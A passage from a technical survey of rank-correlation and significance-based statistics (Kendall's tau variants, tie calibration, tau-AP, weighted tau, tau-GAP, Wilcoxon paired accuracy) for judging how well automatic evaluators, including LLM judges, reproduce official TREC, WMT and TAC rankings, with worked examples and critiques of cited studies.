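| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − T)/(C + D + T) | .733 |
| 2013 | (C − D)/(C + D) | 1 |
| 2014–2016 | (C − D)/(C + D + T) | .867 |
| 2021–2022 | tau-b | .931 |

The first three formulas leave out pairs that people tied. Kocmi and Federmann date the switch to tau-b to 2022 rather than 2021.

The 2010 rule counts a tie as a mistake, so this evaluator gets the same .733 as X, which reverses both pairs. A metric that ties every pair gets −1, the same as one that reverses every pair. Joty and colleagues had this problem with a measure that compares only the discourse structure of translations, meaning how their clauses relate to each other. Its system-level rho was .807, almost equal to that of BLEU, the standard word-matching metric, but its segment-level tau under the 2012 rule was −.433. The measure was weak on single segments in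 any case, but they attribute part of the low tau to the many ties it produced.

Under that rule, breaking ties at random improves a metric's result. Deutsch and colleagues calculated that it would raise the result for MaTESe, a metric that often gives equal scores, from −.459 to about .15, even though it adds no information about the translations.

### "Ties Matter" and tie calibration

By 2022, ties in the human ratings had become informative. Expert translators were marking individual errors, and in 40% of the English–German pairs neither translation had any. Counting other equal scores, 53% of pairs were tied. None of the existing versions of tau gave a metric credit for recognising these ties.

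Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six items that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, reversing one pair. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, ordering the six pairs that people tied. Tau-b is .78 for the first metric and .77 for the second, while gamma is higher for the second.

They also found that a metric could raise its average tau-b by giving equal scores where its ranking was uncertain. Tau-b is undefined when all scores for a segment are equal, and the usual scripts dropped such segments from the average. MaTESe had a higher tau-b than the metric Metric-X (.281 against .270), but its average covered only 773 segments, against 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 segments, Metric-X had .296. The same can happen with any per-topic tau-b or rho, so a topic-level comparison of evaluators has to use the same topics for all of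 them.

They proposed a pairwise accuracy that includes ties, defined as the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly ties. It is always defined, and in the example it is .93 for the first metric and .60 for the second. But it puts metrics with finely graded scores at a disadvantage because they almost never produce an exact tie. Tie calibration corrects for this by trying every difference between two scores as a threshold, treating any two translations whose scores differ by less than the threshold as tied, and keeping the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

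WMT adopted the method for single segments in 2023 and still used it in 2025 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). For whole systems, WMT now uses a measure that also accounts for how certain each difference is.

On the English–German data, a dummy metric that tied every pair got a calibrated accuracy of .534 because so many pairs were tied, and the best real metric got .605. The threshold is also chosen on the test data and may not carry over to other data. On Chinese–English, where 23% of pairs were tied in 2021 and 41% in 2022, the best threshold for one year did not suit the other. Deutsch and colleagues argue that choosing the threshold on the test set is still fair, since every metric gets the same treatment.

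A threshold can also be applied to the official scores, a possibility Urbano and Marrero raised in 2017. If official averages less than .02 apart count as ties in the running example, A ties with B and C with D. X's two swaps then have little effect, and its tau-b is .931. Y still reverses E and F, and its tau-b is .788. But such ties do not always form a ranking. With averages of .55, .54 and .53 and a threshold of .015, the first system ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third do not tie. Average ranks have no meaning for such a set, so rho cannot be computed, and only statistics that compare systems pair by pair can be used.

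## Giving more weight to the top of the ranking

Treating close official scores as ties makes X look better than Y. Someone who wants the evaluator to find the best system would prefer Y, which puts A first. Plain tau is .733 for both.

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, object that tau gives errors at the bottom of a list the same weight as errors at the top, although people usually rank TREC systems to identify the best ones. In their main example, they ranked the runs from TREC 8 (1999) by TREC's full judgments, then by a much smaller set that covered only the first document each run returned for each topic. Tau between the two rankings was .733. Among the ten best runs it was −.378, with 31 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. Among the ten worst it was .955, with one pair in the wrong order.

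*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding by Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz about automatic relevance judgments. Over 75 systems, tau between the automatic and manual rankings was .89, but it fell to .51 as Clarke and Dietz removed the lowest-ranked systems until only the top 20 remained. These values mean that the two rankings order about 153 of the 2,775 pairs differently across all 75 systems, and about 47 of the 190 pairs within the top 20. The top 20 therefore account for about 31% of the disagreements with only 7% of the pairs. Balog and colleagues quote Clarke and Dietz's conclusion that tau is "less informative for assessing progress at the top of the leaderboard".

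### Tau-AP

If we pick two systems at random, the probability p that both rankings put them in the same order is the pairwise accuracy, and plain tau is 2p − 1.

In Yilmaz and colleagues' version of the experiment, we pick a system at random from the automatic ranking, excluding the first, then pick one of the systems above it at random and check whether the official ranking also puts that second system higher. They took the idea from average precision, a common measure of search results, which has a very similar description: we pick a relevant document at random, then pick a document at or above it at random and check whether that one is relevant too.

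The system in position i has i − 1 systems above it. Let C(i) be the number of those that the official ranking also places above it. The chance of a correct pair is then C(i)/(i − 1), and averaging over the n − 1 positions and rescaling to run from −1 to 1 gives

tau-AP = 2/(n − 1) × (sum of C(i)/(i − 1) for i = 2 to n) − 1.

| Position i | System in X | C(i)/(i − 1) | System in Y | C(i)/(i − 1) |
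|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0/1 | B | 1/1 |
| 3 | D | 2/2 | D | 2/2 |
| 4 | C | 2/3 | C | 2/3 |
| 5 | E | 4/4 | F | 4/4 |
| 6 | F | 5/5 | E | 4/5 |
| Sum | | 3.667 | | 4.467 |

With n = 6 the multiplier is 2/5, so X has a tau-AP of .467 and Y has .787. Swapping A and B lowers tau-AP by .4, swapping C and D lowers it by .133, and swapping E and F lowers it by .08. Each of these swaps lowers plain tau by .133.

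Tau-AP is easiest to interpret alongside tau. Yilmaz and colleagues proved that the two are equal on average when errors are spread evenly over the list, and that tau-AP is lower when errors are more likely towards the top. For the cheap TREC 8 judgments, tau-AP was .609 against a tau of .733. A list with the same tau but randomly placed errors had a tau-AP of .736. A gap between the two does not always mean that errors are concentrated near the top, since some unusual patterns of error also produce one.

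Two rankings can have a high tau and still disagree about the top systems. Researchers often treat rankings with a tau of .9 or more as equivalent. In a TREC 7 example, the judgments covered only documents retrieved by one manual run (a run in which people helped with the search). The resulting ranking had a tau of .954 with the official one and a tau-AP of .864, but the run it put first was officially 11th. When Yilmaz and colleagues left out the other manual runs, tau barely changed (.956), while tau-AP rose to .939.

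Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, applied tau-AP to GPT-4's judgments for five years of TREC's Deep Learning track, scoring the runs with two measures. Tau-AP was lower than tau in all ten comparisons, and they concluded that GPT-4's judgments cannot identify the best systems. Some runs moved more than 40 places in the ranking.

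The study's design weakens that conclusion. GPT-4 labelled only the topics without human judgments, so the two rankings share no topics. Even a perfect grader would have reordered systems with close scores, and if those systems are mostly near the top, tau-AP would fall below tau without any grading error.

The original tauAP formula assumes there are no ties. The *ircor* package on CRAN includes two versions for tied scores, tauAP_a and tauAP_b, which correspond to tau-a and tau-b. TREC AutoJudge's autojudge-evaluate offers the b version as `tauap_b`.

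### Vigna's weighted tau

Sebastiano Vigna keeps the pair counting of tau and gives each pair a weight. In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, he recommends 1/r + 1/s for a pair of systems ranked r and s. Without ties,

weighted tau = 1 − 2 × (weight of the discordant pairs) / (weight of all pairs).

For six systems, the pair weights sum to 12.25. The pair A–B has weight 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, C–D has 1/3 + 1/4 = .583, and E–F has 1/5 + 1/6 = .367. X reverses A–B and C–D, so its weighted tau is 1 − 2 × 2.083/12.25 = .660. Y reverses C–D and E–F, so its weighted tau is 1 − 2 × .95/12.25 = .845. Ties shrink the denominator, as in tau-b.

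Top-weighting can also raise a correlation that plain tau makes too low, as in Vigna's own data. He ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by number of incoming links and by PageRank, a measure of importance that also takes account of where the links come from. The top of the two lists looked almost identical, yet tau was only .75. Among pages with one or two incoming links it was .31, so a huge, nearly disordered tail was pulling the overall figure down.

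SciPy provides this statistic as `weightedtau`, which by default gives the largest weights to the largest values. Average scores can therefore go in unchanged, but rank numbers, where 1 is best, need a minus sign. The direction is easy to get wrong. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, used `weightedtau` to compare which internal parts of two models were most accurate on medical vocabulary. They negated the accuracies first because they understood the function to rank in ascending order. SciPy's documentation describes a descending order, and if so, the negation gave the most weight to the least accurate parts. Evaluators X and Y are a convenient check because their values swap when the direction is wrong, giving X .845 and Y .660.

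### "Weighted tau" names no single statistic

Vigna's sum of reciprocal ranks is one of many possible weightings. Grace Shieh's older proposal multiplies the weights of the two items, which SciPy also offers as an option. The table applies four rules to X, Y and the order F A B C D E, in which the worst system moves to first place.

| Statistic | X | Y | F A B C D E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tau | .733 | .733 | .333 |
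| Tau-AP | .467 | .787 | .087 |
| Weighted tau, 1/r + 1/s | .660 | .845 | .219 |
| Weighted tau, 1/r × 1/s | .483 | .897 | .188 |

All three weighted statistics rank Y above X, but X's value ranges from .467 to .660. The result also depends on how fast the weights fall. Vigna found that logarithmic weights gave results too close to plain tau, while weights that fall with the square of the rank made the result depend almost entirely on the first few items. *Weighting by Tying* lists further variants, including weighted forms of rho and a weighted Kendall distance, which is not a correlation.

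A paper that reports "weighted tau" without a formula therefore leaves the reader unsure how it was computed. Li and colleagues do this in their study of DoGMaTiQ, a pipeline that uses a language model to write nuggets as questions with answers. They compared two versions, one built on Anthropic's Claude and one on Llama, against human scores for RAGTIME reports. Both versions had a tau of .505, but the Claude version had a weighted tau of .383 and the Llama version .287. They inferred that the Claude version is much better at ordering the top systems. A weighted statistic should reveal this kind of difference, but the size of the difference depends on the formula, which the paper does not give.

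The choice of reference ranking can matter even more than the weights, because "near the top" may mean near the top of the official ranking, the automatic one, or both. Tau-AP takes positions from the automatic ranking and treats the official one as the truth. For the automatic ranking F A B C D E, this gives .087. If the user passes the two rankings to the software in the wrong order, the result is .600, because the positions then come from the official ranking, where F is last and its error counts only once.

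Vigna's statistic has the same problem. With weights from the official ranks, F A B C D E scores .491, because F is officially last and its pairs get little weight. With weights from the automatic ranks, it scores −.053. SciPy averages the two by default, which gives the .219. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest a similar average, the symmetric tau-AP, for cases where neither ranking is the truth. It gives .343 here.

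For meta-evaluation, weights from the automatic ranking suit a user who will act on the evaluator's top choices, because a poor system in first place then lowers the coefficient a lot. Weights from the official ranking suit a user who mainly wants to avoid missing good systems. The choice makes no difference for X and Y, since they only swap neighbouring systems.

### Keeping only the top systems

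The simplest way to focus on the top is to keep only the top systems and compute plain tau on them. Autojudge-evaluate accepts requests such as `kendall@15` for this. Results can depend heavily on the cutoff. The next table keeps the official top two, three or four systems of the running example.

| Systems kept | Tau for X | Tau for Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | −1 | 1 |
| A, B, C | .333 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | .333 | .667 |

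Adding one more system changes Y's result from perfect agreement to .667 and X's from complete disagreement to .333. Some researchers use the share of systems common to both top-k lists, but this also jumps, with values of 1, .667 and 1 at these three cuts for both evaluators. It also ignores order, so X scores 1 for its top two even though it ranks them in the wrong order.

Cutting the list also lowers tau for a reason unrelated to how well the evaluator ranks the top systems. A good system and a bad one are easy to put in the right order, and removing the bad systems removes those easy pairs. This is one reason Balog and colleagues distrust a high tau computed over both good and bad systems.

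To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that 75 systems have evenly spaced official averages and that the evaluator adds random noise of the same size to each. If the noise lowers tau over all 75 to .89, the expected tau is about .64 over the top 20 and also over the bottom 20. So perhaps two thirds of the fall from .89 to .51 in Clarke and Dietz would occur even with an evaluator that is no worse at the top than elsewhere. The remaining third could come from closer scores among the top systems or from a real weakness in the judge. The TREC 8 example is harder to explain this way, because a narrower range should also lower tau for the ten worst runs, and their tau was .955.

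Selecting the top systems by official score has another drawback, because a system gets there partly on merit and partly because the sample of topics favoured it, and the automatic evaluator cannot reproduce that luck. Selecting by the automatic ranking has the same problem in reverse.

Li and colleagues avoided both by selecting runs without looking at scores. They took the run each team had marked as its highest priority, which left 12 of the 59 RAGTIME runs. These runs are likely to be strong, though not necessarily the best. But 12 runs form only 66 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by .03.

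### Discounting swaps between close scores

None of these top-weighted statistics uses the size of the difference between two systems, so they penalize X for swapping A and B as much as they would if A had beaten B by .30.

In 2000, Buckley and Voorhees proposed ignoring any swap in which the two scores differ by less than a "fuzziness value", for example 5% of the smaller score. This correction is much like the threshold on official scores. With it, X has no errors that count and Y has one.

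Gao and Oard, in *A Head-Weighted Gap-Sensitive Correlation Coefficient*, wanted to avoid choosing a threshold. Their tau-GAP ("Gap And Position") keeps the structure of tau-AP but replaces the count of correct pairs at each position with the sum of their official score differences:

tau-GAP = 2/(n − 1) × (sum over i = 2 to n of [gaps of the correct pairs at i] / [gaps of all pairs at i]) − 1.

If all gaps are equal, tau-GAP reduces to tau-AP. At position 4 in X's ranking, C stands below B, A and D. The official gaps between C and them are .06, .07 and .01, and only the pair with D is in the wrong order. The fraction for this position is therefore .13/.14 = .93, compared with .67 in tau-AP. Overall, X has a tau-GAP of .571 and Y has .900.

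X remains well behind Y, even though X's errors involve tiny gaps and Y's include a large one. This is because position 2 has only one system above it. The same gap appears in the numerator and the denominator if the pair is in the right order, so the fraction is 1, and it is 0 otherwise. In a field of six, reversing the top two systems lowers the coefficient by .4 whether they are .01 or .30 apart. If their official scores are equal, the fraction is undefined. The coefficient therefore does not discount small gaps between the top two systems, where readers of a leaderboard may want the discount most.

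Further down, tau-GAP works as intended, though its differences from tau-AP are modest. Gao and Oard tested every pair of 61 TREC 5 systems with a paired t-test over 50 topics, then swapped five randomly chosen pairs in the ranking, repeating this 50 times. When the swapped pairs differed significantly, tau-AP averaged .68 and tau-GAP .65. When they did not, tau-AP averaged .92 and tau-GAP .97. (The paper gives the share of non-significant pairs as 63% in one place and 37% in another.) Gao and Oard also note that tau-GAP assumes equal score differences matter equally to users, which studies of searchers do not support.

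The 2026 Rag4Reports challenge, in which teams built evaluators for RAGTIME reports, sorts its results table by a statistic called tau-gap and lists Kendall's tau beside it. The organisers' own evaluator has a tau-gap of .470 and a Kendall's tau of .636. The name suggests Gao and Oard's formula, but the task description mentions only a "correlation" with the ranking from human annotations. *Crucible @ Rag4Reports* (Dietz and Yang) and *UNH @ Rag4Reports* (Tran, McCarthy and colleagues), both from participating teams, reproduce the table without defining tau-gap. Until someone publishes a definition, these values can safely be compared with each other but not with tau-AP or tau-GAP values from elsewhere.

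### The cost in noise

Top-weighting makes the result depend more heavily on a few pairs. For the 46 search runs of the 2025 RAG track, the order of the first two runs carries 1/45 of the weight in tau-AP and 1/1,035 in tau.

Suppose an evaluator cannot tell A from B, or C from D, and orders each of those pairs at random, but orders all other pairs correctly. Its tau will be 1, .867 or .733, and its tau-AP will be 1, .867, .6 or .467. The standard deviation is .09 for tau, .13 for SciPy's weighted tau and .21 for tau-AP. The same evaluator could therefore get a tau-AP of .467 or 1, depending only on how it happened to order those two pairs.

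The gap widens with more systems. If the evaluator randomly orders each neighbouring pair among 46 runs (first and second, third and fourth, and so on), the standard deviation is about .005 for tau and .025 for tau-AP. A difference of .03 in tau-AP between two evaluators could therefore be due to chance.

This penalty applies only to some kinds of error. For an evaluator that orders six systems at random, the standard deviations are almost equal, at .355 for tau and .357 for tau-AP. Tau-AP is noisier than tau when most mistakes swap neighbouring systems, as they do for a good evaluator.

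Published evidence on how much top-weighted statistics vary by chance is only indirect. Yilmaz and colleagues left the sampling distribution of tau-AP to future work. Across Otero and colleagues' five years of data, with nDCG as the measure, tau ranged from .80 to .90 and tau-AP from .77 to .85, so tau-AP varied no more than tau did. They also computed rank-biased overlap, which measures how many systems two lists share at each depth, and set it to focus on the first three or four runs. It ranged from .54 to .97. The systems differed from year to year, as did chance effects, but such a wide range suggests that a statistic based on three or four runs is weak evidence about the evaluator.

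Li and colleagues' figures show the same pattern, but more weakly. Between all 59 runs and the 12 priority runs, tau changed by an average of .10 across five sets of nuggets, and weighted tau by .14. For the main version of DoGMaTiQ, tau rose from .734 to .748 and weighted tau fell from .747 to .687. They describe the pipeline as robust to the choice of systems, which fits the small rise in tau better than the larger fall in weighted tau.

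### Does the top deserve the extra weight?

One objection is that the weights are arbitrary. Yilmaz and colleagues raised it against earlier proposals, which require the user to set a penalty for each kind of error in advance. Their own weights follow from a random experiment, so a tau-AP of .787 means that if someone picks a system at random from the list and then another at random from those above it, the pair is in the right order 89% of the time. But the experiment is itself a choice, and someone comparing two systems in the middle of the table has no reason to draw pairs that way.

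The objection about close scores is more serious. The best systems often have nearly equal official scores, since strong teams tend to use similar methods. If another set of topics would reverse A and B, their official order is a poor standard, yet a top-weighted statistic gives this pair the most weight. A low tau-AP may then show only that the official ranking is uncertain at the top.

Defenders of top-weighting can fairly reply that errors at the top are sometimes systematic. In the TREC 7 example, the errors came from the manual runs, which found relevant documents that other runs missed. UMBRELA's failure on the re-sorted runs was also a bias towards one kind of system, and more topics would not have removed it. Bias for or against whatever is new about the leading systems does the most damage to research, and it barely changes plain tau over a large field of systems.

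Weighted tau cannot distinguish random swaps from biased ones, because both lower the coefficient by the same amount when they occur at the same position. Comparing the evaluator's tau-AP with the tau-AP between two independent sets of human judgments on the same systems would help. If the human rankings agree no better at the top, the evaluator's low value is not evidence against it. A more direct remedy, which Gao and Oard propose for future versions of their coefficient, is to ignore any score difference that is not statistically reliable.

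## Wilcoxon paired accuracy: testing each pair of systems

Gao and Oard's remedy needs a rule for deciding which score differences are reliable. To decide this, Wilcoxon paired accuracy runs a significance test on each pair of systems. It builds on pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the evaluator puts in the official order.

### Pairwise accuracy is tau on another scale

Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (tau + 1)/2, so the two statistics always rank evaluators in the same order. Accuracy halves the differences between evaluators, so a lead of .04 in tau becomes .02, and guessing has an expected score of .5 instead of 0. People find accuracy easier to read, but when a table reports both, the accuracy column can add information only if there are ties.

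Like tau, pairwise accuracy penalizes X for swapping A and B as much as it penalizes Y for swapping E and F. We need the per-topic scores to treat those errors differently.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Suppose two systems answer the same eight topics, and the differences between their scores (first minus second) are +.10, +.05, −.02, +.08, +.12, −.03, +.07 and +.04. The test ranks these differences by absolute value, then gives each rank the sign of its difference.

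| Difference | −.02 | −.03 | +.04 | +.05 | +.07 | +.08 | +.10 | +.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The ranks of the positive differences add up to 33 and those of the negative differences to 3. The null hypothesis is that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero. Under it, each rank is equally likely to be positive or negative, and all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs are equally likely. In five of them the negative ranks add up to 3 or less: no negative ranks, only rank 1, only rank 2, only rank 3, or ranks 1 and 2 together. In another five, the positive ranks add up to 3 or less. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 10/256 = .039, so the difference is significant at the usual .05 level.

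The test uses the sizes of the differences only to rank them. If the largest difference were .60 instead of .12, the p-value would still be .039. This makes the test resistant to a single outlier topic, such as one where the evaluator failed to parse an answer and returned zero.

The usual form of the test drops any topic on which the two systems have the same score, and it gives differences of equal size the average of their ranks. Language models that grade on a short scale produce many identical scores and many differences of equal size. If an evaluator gives two systems the same grade on 14 of 22 topics, the test has only eight topics left. Computers store .3 − .2 and .2 − .1 as slightly different numbers, so the differences need rounding before ranking, or the program will miss some ties.

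### Two ways to build the accuracy

In the running example, suppose that Wilcoxon tests on the official per-topic scores show a significant difference between the systems in every pair except A–B and C–D. The official data then establish the order of 13 of the 15 pairs.

The direction version of Wilcoxon paired accuracy keeps only those 13 pairs and counts how many the evaluator's averages put in the official order. X's two mistakes, A–B and C–D, are not among the 13, so X gets 13/13. Y's swap of C and D is also excluded, but its swap of E and F counts, so Y gets 12/13 = .923. Z gets 13/13.

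The verdict version keeps all 15 pairs and tests each one twice, first on the official scores and then on the automatic scores. Each test has one of three verdicts: the first system is better, the second is better, or there is no significant difference. The statistic is the share of pairs with the same verdict both times. It depends on the evaluators' per-topic scores, so suppose that X's tests are significant for the same 13 pairs as the official tests, in the same direction. Y's tests are also significant for these 13 pairs, but they put F above E. Z's scores vary so much from topic to topic that its tests are significant for only five pairs.

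| Official test | Evaluator's test | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Significant, same direction | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Significant | Significant, opposite direction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Significant | Not significant | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Not significant | Significant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not significant | Not significant | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the top and bottom rows gives 15/15 for X, 14/15 = .933 for Y and 7/15 = .467 for Z.

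X now beats Y under both versions of paired accuracy, although its tau-AP was lower (.467 against .787). Both statistics are computed correctly, but they handle the pair A–B differently. Tau-AP takes the official order of A and B as correct and gives that pair the largest weight, while the paired accuracies treat the order as unknown.

Z has perfect paired accuracy under one version and poor accuracy under the other, and which result matters depends on how Z is used. The poor result doesn't matter to a track organiser who publishes a leaderboard from Z's averages. But a researcher who tests a new system against a baseline on Z's per-topic scores would miss eight of the 13 differences that can be established from the official scores.

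The direction version requires the official per-topic scores but only the averages from the evaluator, while the verdict version requires the full per-topic scores from both, restricted to the same topics.

### Where the statistic comes from

Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2013) worked out the verdict version for automatic summarisation in *A Decade of Automatic Content Evaluation of News Summaries*. They studied ROUGE, a family of metrics that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with summaries written by people. Their data came from four years of the Text Analysis Conference, another NIST evaluation, with 44 to 48 sets of news articles for each task. Assessors scored the systems by hand for responsiveness, which rates how well a summary meets the reader's need, and with the pyramid score, which measures how much of the content of several human summaries it covers.

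Rankel and colleagues kept the best 30 systems for each task to test whether the metrics could compare very good systems. For each of the 435 pairs, they ran one Wilcoxon test on the human scores and one on the ROUGE scores, and reported how often the two tests agreed. They objected that a correlation coefficient has no plain meaning and cannot take account of significance. The objection about significance is sound. The objection about meaning applies to rho but hardly to tau, which converts exactly into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

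John Conroy, one of the 2013 authors, co-wrote two recent papers that apply the idea to language models. *Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025) tested an evaluator on 51 runs, 17 per language, from a 2024 TREC pilot task in which systems wrote English reports from Chinese, Russian or Farsi news. Human assessors had judged every run on the same 21 topics. Llama-3.3 70B made the automatic judgments, and the paper reported Kendall's tau and an accuracy based on whether two Wilcoxon tests agree about a pair of runs. Agreement was good for the share of expected facts that a report covers and particularly strong for the share of sentences that their citations support.

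Conroy, Green and colleagues, in *Team IDACCS at TREC 2025*, analysed the same pilot task for all five of its measures in each language. They reported a confidence level, which is how often the automatic test finds no difference when the manual test finds none; a power, which is how often the automatic test finds a difference when the manual test does; and an accuracy, which combines the two. Accuracy was about 81% for the coverage of expected facts in the Russian task, which would be some 26 disagreements among the 136 pairs that 17 runs form. The results for Chinese and Persian were somewhat weaker.

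Conroy and colleagues count a pair as agreement if both tests reject the null hypothesis or neither does, even if the two tests reject in opposite directions. Under this definition Y would get 15/15, because both its test and the official test on E and F are significant. Rankel and colleagues do not specify how they treat pairs with significant results in opposite directions. Such pairs should be rare for a decent evaluator, and Conroy and colleagues also report tau, which would be low for an evaluator that often reversed the order. Still, accuracy based only on rejection should not be reported alone.

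The closest precedent for the direction version is in machine translation. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) collected 2.3 million human judgments of sentences from 4,380 translation systems. To estimate how often a metric would lead a developer to release the worse of two systems, they measured the share of system pairs on which the metric and the human ratings preferred the same system. They also computed this share using only the pairs whose human ratings differed significantly under a Wilcoxon test.

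| Statistic | Pairs counted | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 15 | .867 | .867 | 1 |
| Direction version | 13 | 1 | .923 | 1 |
| Verdict version | 15 | 1 | .933 | .467 |
| Rejection-only accuracy | 15 | 1 | 1 | .467 |

Neither Rankel and colleagues nor the two later papers with Conroy call their statistic Wilcoxon paired accuracy. Li and colleagues' DoGMaTiQ study has a column headed "WPA", which probably stands for that name. But all seven values in the column are within .004 of (tau + 1)/2. For example, the main Claude version has a tau of .734, which converts to .867, and a WPA of .866. The weakest Llama version has a tau of .296, which converts to .648, and a WPA of .648.

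A statistic that dropped the unreliable pairs, or gave credit for agreeing that two systems do not differ, would be very unlikely to follow tau this closely across seven rows. Whatever its label, the column is in effect plain pairwise accuracy, and it adds no information to the tau column beside it. In any paper that reports both figures, if the accuracy equals (tau + 1)/2 to two decimals in every row, the significance test probably played no part in it.

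### Credit for finding nothing

The verdict version gives an evaluator credit for agreeing that two systems do not differ significantly. When few official differences are significant, an evaluator can get most of that credit without measuring anything.

In Rankel and colleagues' data, between 5 and 190 of the 435 pairs differed significantly in their human scores, depending on the task. The average was about 83 pairs for responsiveness and 119 for the pyramid score. A program that declared every pair "not significantly different" would therefore agree with the human tests on 81% of pairs for responsiveness and 73% for the pyramid score.

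| | Responsiveness | Pyramid score |
|---|---|---|
| Best ROUGE variant, order only | .64 | .69 |
| Best ROUGE variant, with significance | .73 | .74 |
| Program that never finds a difference | .81 | .73 |

On responsiveness, none of the eight ROUGE variants matched the program that always answers "no difference", and on the pyramid score the best of them barely beat it. Rankel and colleagues present the rise in accuracy from .64 to .73 as a considerable reduction in error, and use it to argue that authors should test the significance of their ROUGE gains. The advice is good, but the rise is weak support for it because the two accuracies have different baselines. Guessing gets .50 when only the order counts, while always answering "no difference" gets .81 when that answer is allowed.

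They added precision and recall to address this problem. Precision is the share of the metric's significant differences that the human scores also show, and recall is the share of the human scores' significant differences that the metric finds. ROUGE-1, which counts single words and was the most widely used variant, had a recall of .64 and a precision of .24 on responsiveness. So about three quarters of the significant improvements that researchers would have reported using ROUGE-1 had no support in the human ratings. ROUGE-4, which counts sequences of four words, had lower recall (.40) and somewhat higher precision (.33).

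Requiring several variants to agree before calling a difference significant had a stronger effect. On the pyramid scores from 2008 to 2010, precision rose from .43 for ROUGE-1 alone to .77 for a combination of four variants, while recall fell from .69 to .36. Accuracy was .76 both for this combination and for several smaller ones with different balances of precision and recall, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

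The paper also reports a "balanced accuracy", which appears to be the average of precision and the share of "no difference" verdicts that are correct. The term normally means the average of how often a method finds the differences that exist and how often it reports none when there are none. Under that definition, the four-variant combination could not exceed .68, because its recall is .36, yet the paper gives .76.

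The 2011 data are the extreme case. In one task, the responsiveness ratings separated only 5 of the 435 pairs of systems. Combinations of ROUGE variants found none of these five differences and reported several dozen others, so their precision and recall were zero. Their accuracy was still .88, but a program that reported no differences would have scored .99.

Having few topics has the same effect as having few real differences between systems, because a test on little data rarely reaches significance. With only five topics, the smallest two-sided p-value the Wilcoxon test can produce is 2/32 = .0625. At the usual .05 level, no test on the automatic or official scores can then be significant, so every evaluator gets a perfect verdict accuracy, even one that scores at random.

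The direction version gives no credit for finding no significant difference, but it has a different weakness when there are few topics. Only pairs with large, consistent differences then remain, and almost any evaluator orders those correctly. The denominator also shrinks. With five pairs, one mistake lowers accuracy by .20, and with none, the statistic is undefined. Either kind of paired accuracy is hard to interpret without the number of pairs that the official test found significantly different.

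### The cut at .05

Reporting only whether a difference is significant discards how close the p-value was to the threshold. In the eight-topic example, if the second system's win by .03 had been by .045, that difference would move from rank 2 to rank 3, the negative ranks would sum to 4 instead of 3, and p would be 14/256 = .055. A change of .015 on one topic would therefore change the conclusion from "first system better" to "no significant difference".

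In the verdict version, an official p of .049 and an automatic p of .051 count as a disagreement, although the two sets of scores give nearly the same evidence. An official p of .051 and an automatic p of .95 count as agreement, although the official scores nearly establish a difference and the automatic scores show no sign of one. When many pairs have p-values near .05, the accuracy can change noticeably for reasons that have little to do with the evaluator.

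Z's .467 is partly of this kind. The verdict version would give the same result whether Z's eight missed pairs had p-values of .06 or .80. At .06, Z would be a slightly noisy evaluator that needs a few more topics, but at .80 it would be close to useless for testing.

### When the test contradicts the averages

Suppose two systems answer 12 topics. The first wins one topic by .90 and loses the other eleven by .01, .02 and so on up to .11. The losses add up to .66, so the first system is ahead by .24 in total, or .02 on average, and is higher on the leaderboard. In the Wilcoxon test, its one win has rank 12 and its losses have ranks 1 to 11, which add up to 66. The p-value is .034, so the second system is significantly better under this test.

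Computing the direction version requires deciding whether the averages or the test determine the official order of such a pair. If the official direction comes from the test and the automatic direction from the averages, an evaluator that reproduces every official score exactly will get the pair wrong. Taking both directions from the averages avoids this, but then the pair counts as an established lead for the system with the higher average, even though the test favoured the other. Dropping such pairs and reporting their number seems the most honest solution.

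A paired t-test, which tests the average difference, gives a p-value of about .8 on the same 12 topics, which is not significant. On the eight-topic example, the two tests give similar p-values, about .03 for the t-test and .039 for Wilcoxon.

Which answer is right depends on what "better" should mean. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) argues that averages are often the wrong summary because they ignore that the systems answered the same test items. It recommends ranking systems by how often one beats another, and reports that the choice of method changed which system came out best in about 30% of the 296 evaluations it re-analysed. On this view the second system, which won eleven topics out of twelve, is better and the leaderboard is wrong. But official TREC leaderboards sort systems by their averages, so an evaluator meant to reproduce one has to be tested on averages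 too.

Information retrieval researchers have argued about the Wilcoxon test for years. In *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007) compared five tests on pairs of TREC runs. The t-test, bootstrap and randomisation test largely agreed with one another, but the Wilcoxon test and the sign test, which only counts wins, often did not. Smucker and colleagues recommended that researchers stop using those two to test a difference between averages.

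Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, simulated scores modelled on TREC data so that they knew which systems truly differed. Based on more than 500 million p-values, they too recommended the t-test and advised against Wilcoxon. Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2020), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, found instead that in their simulations the Wilcoxon and sign tests detected more real differences than the t-test and the permutation test, while keeping false alarms acceptably low.

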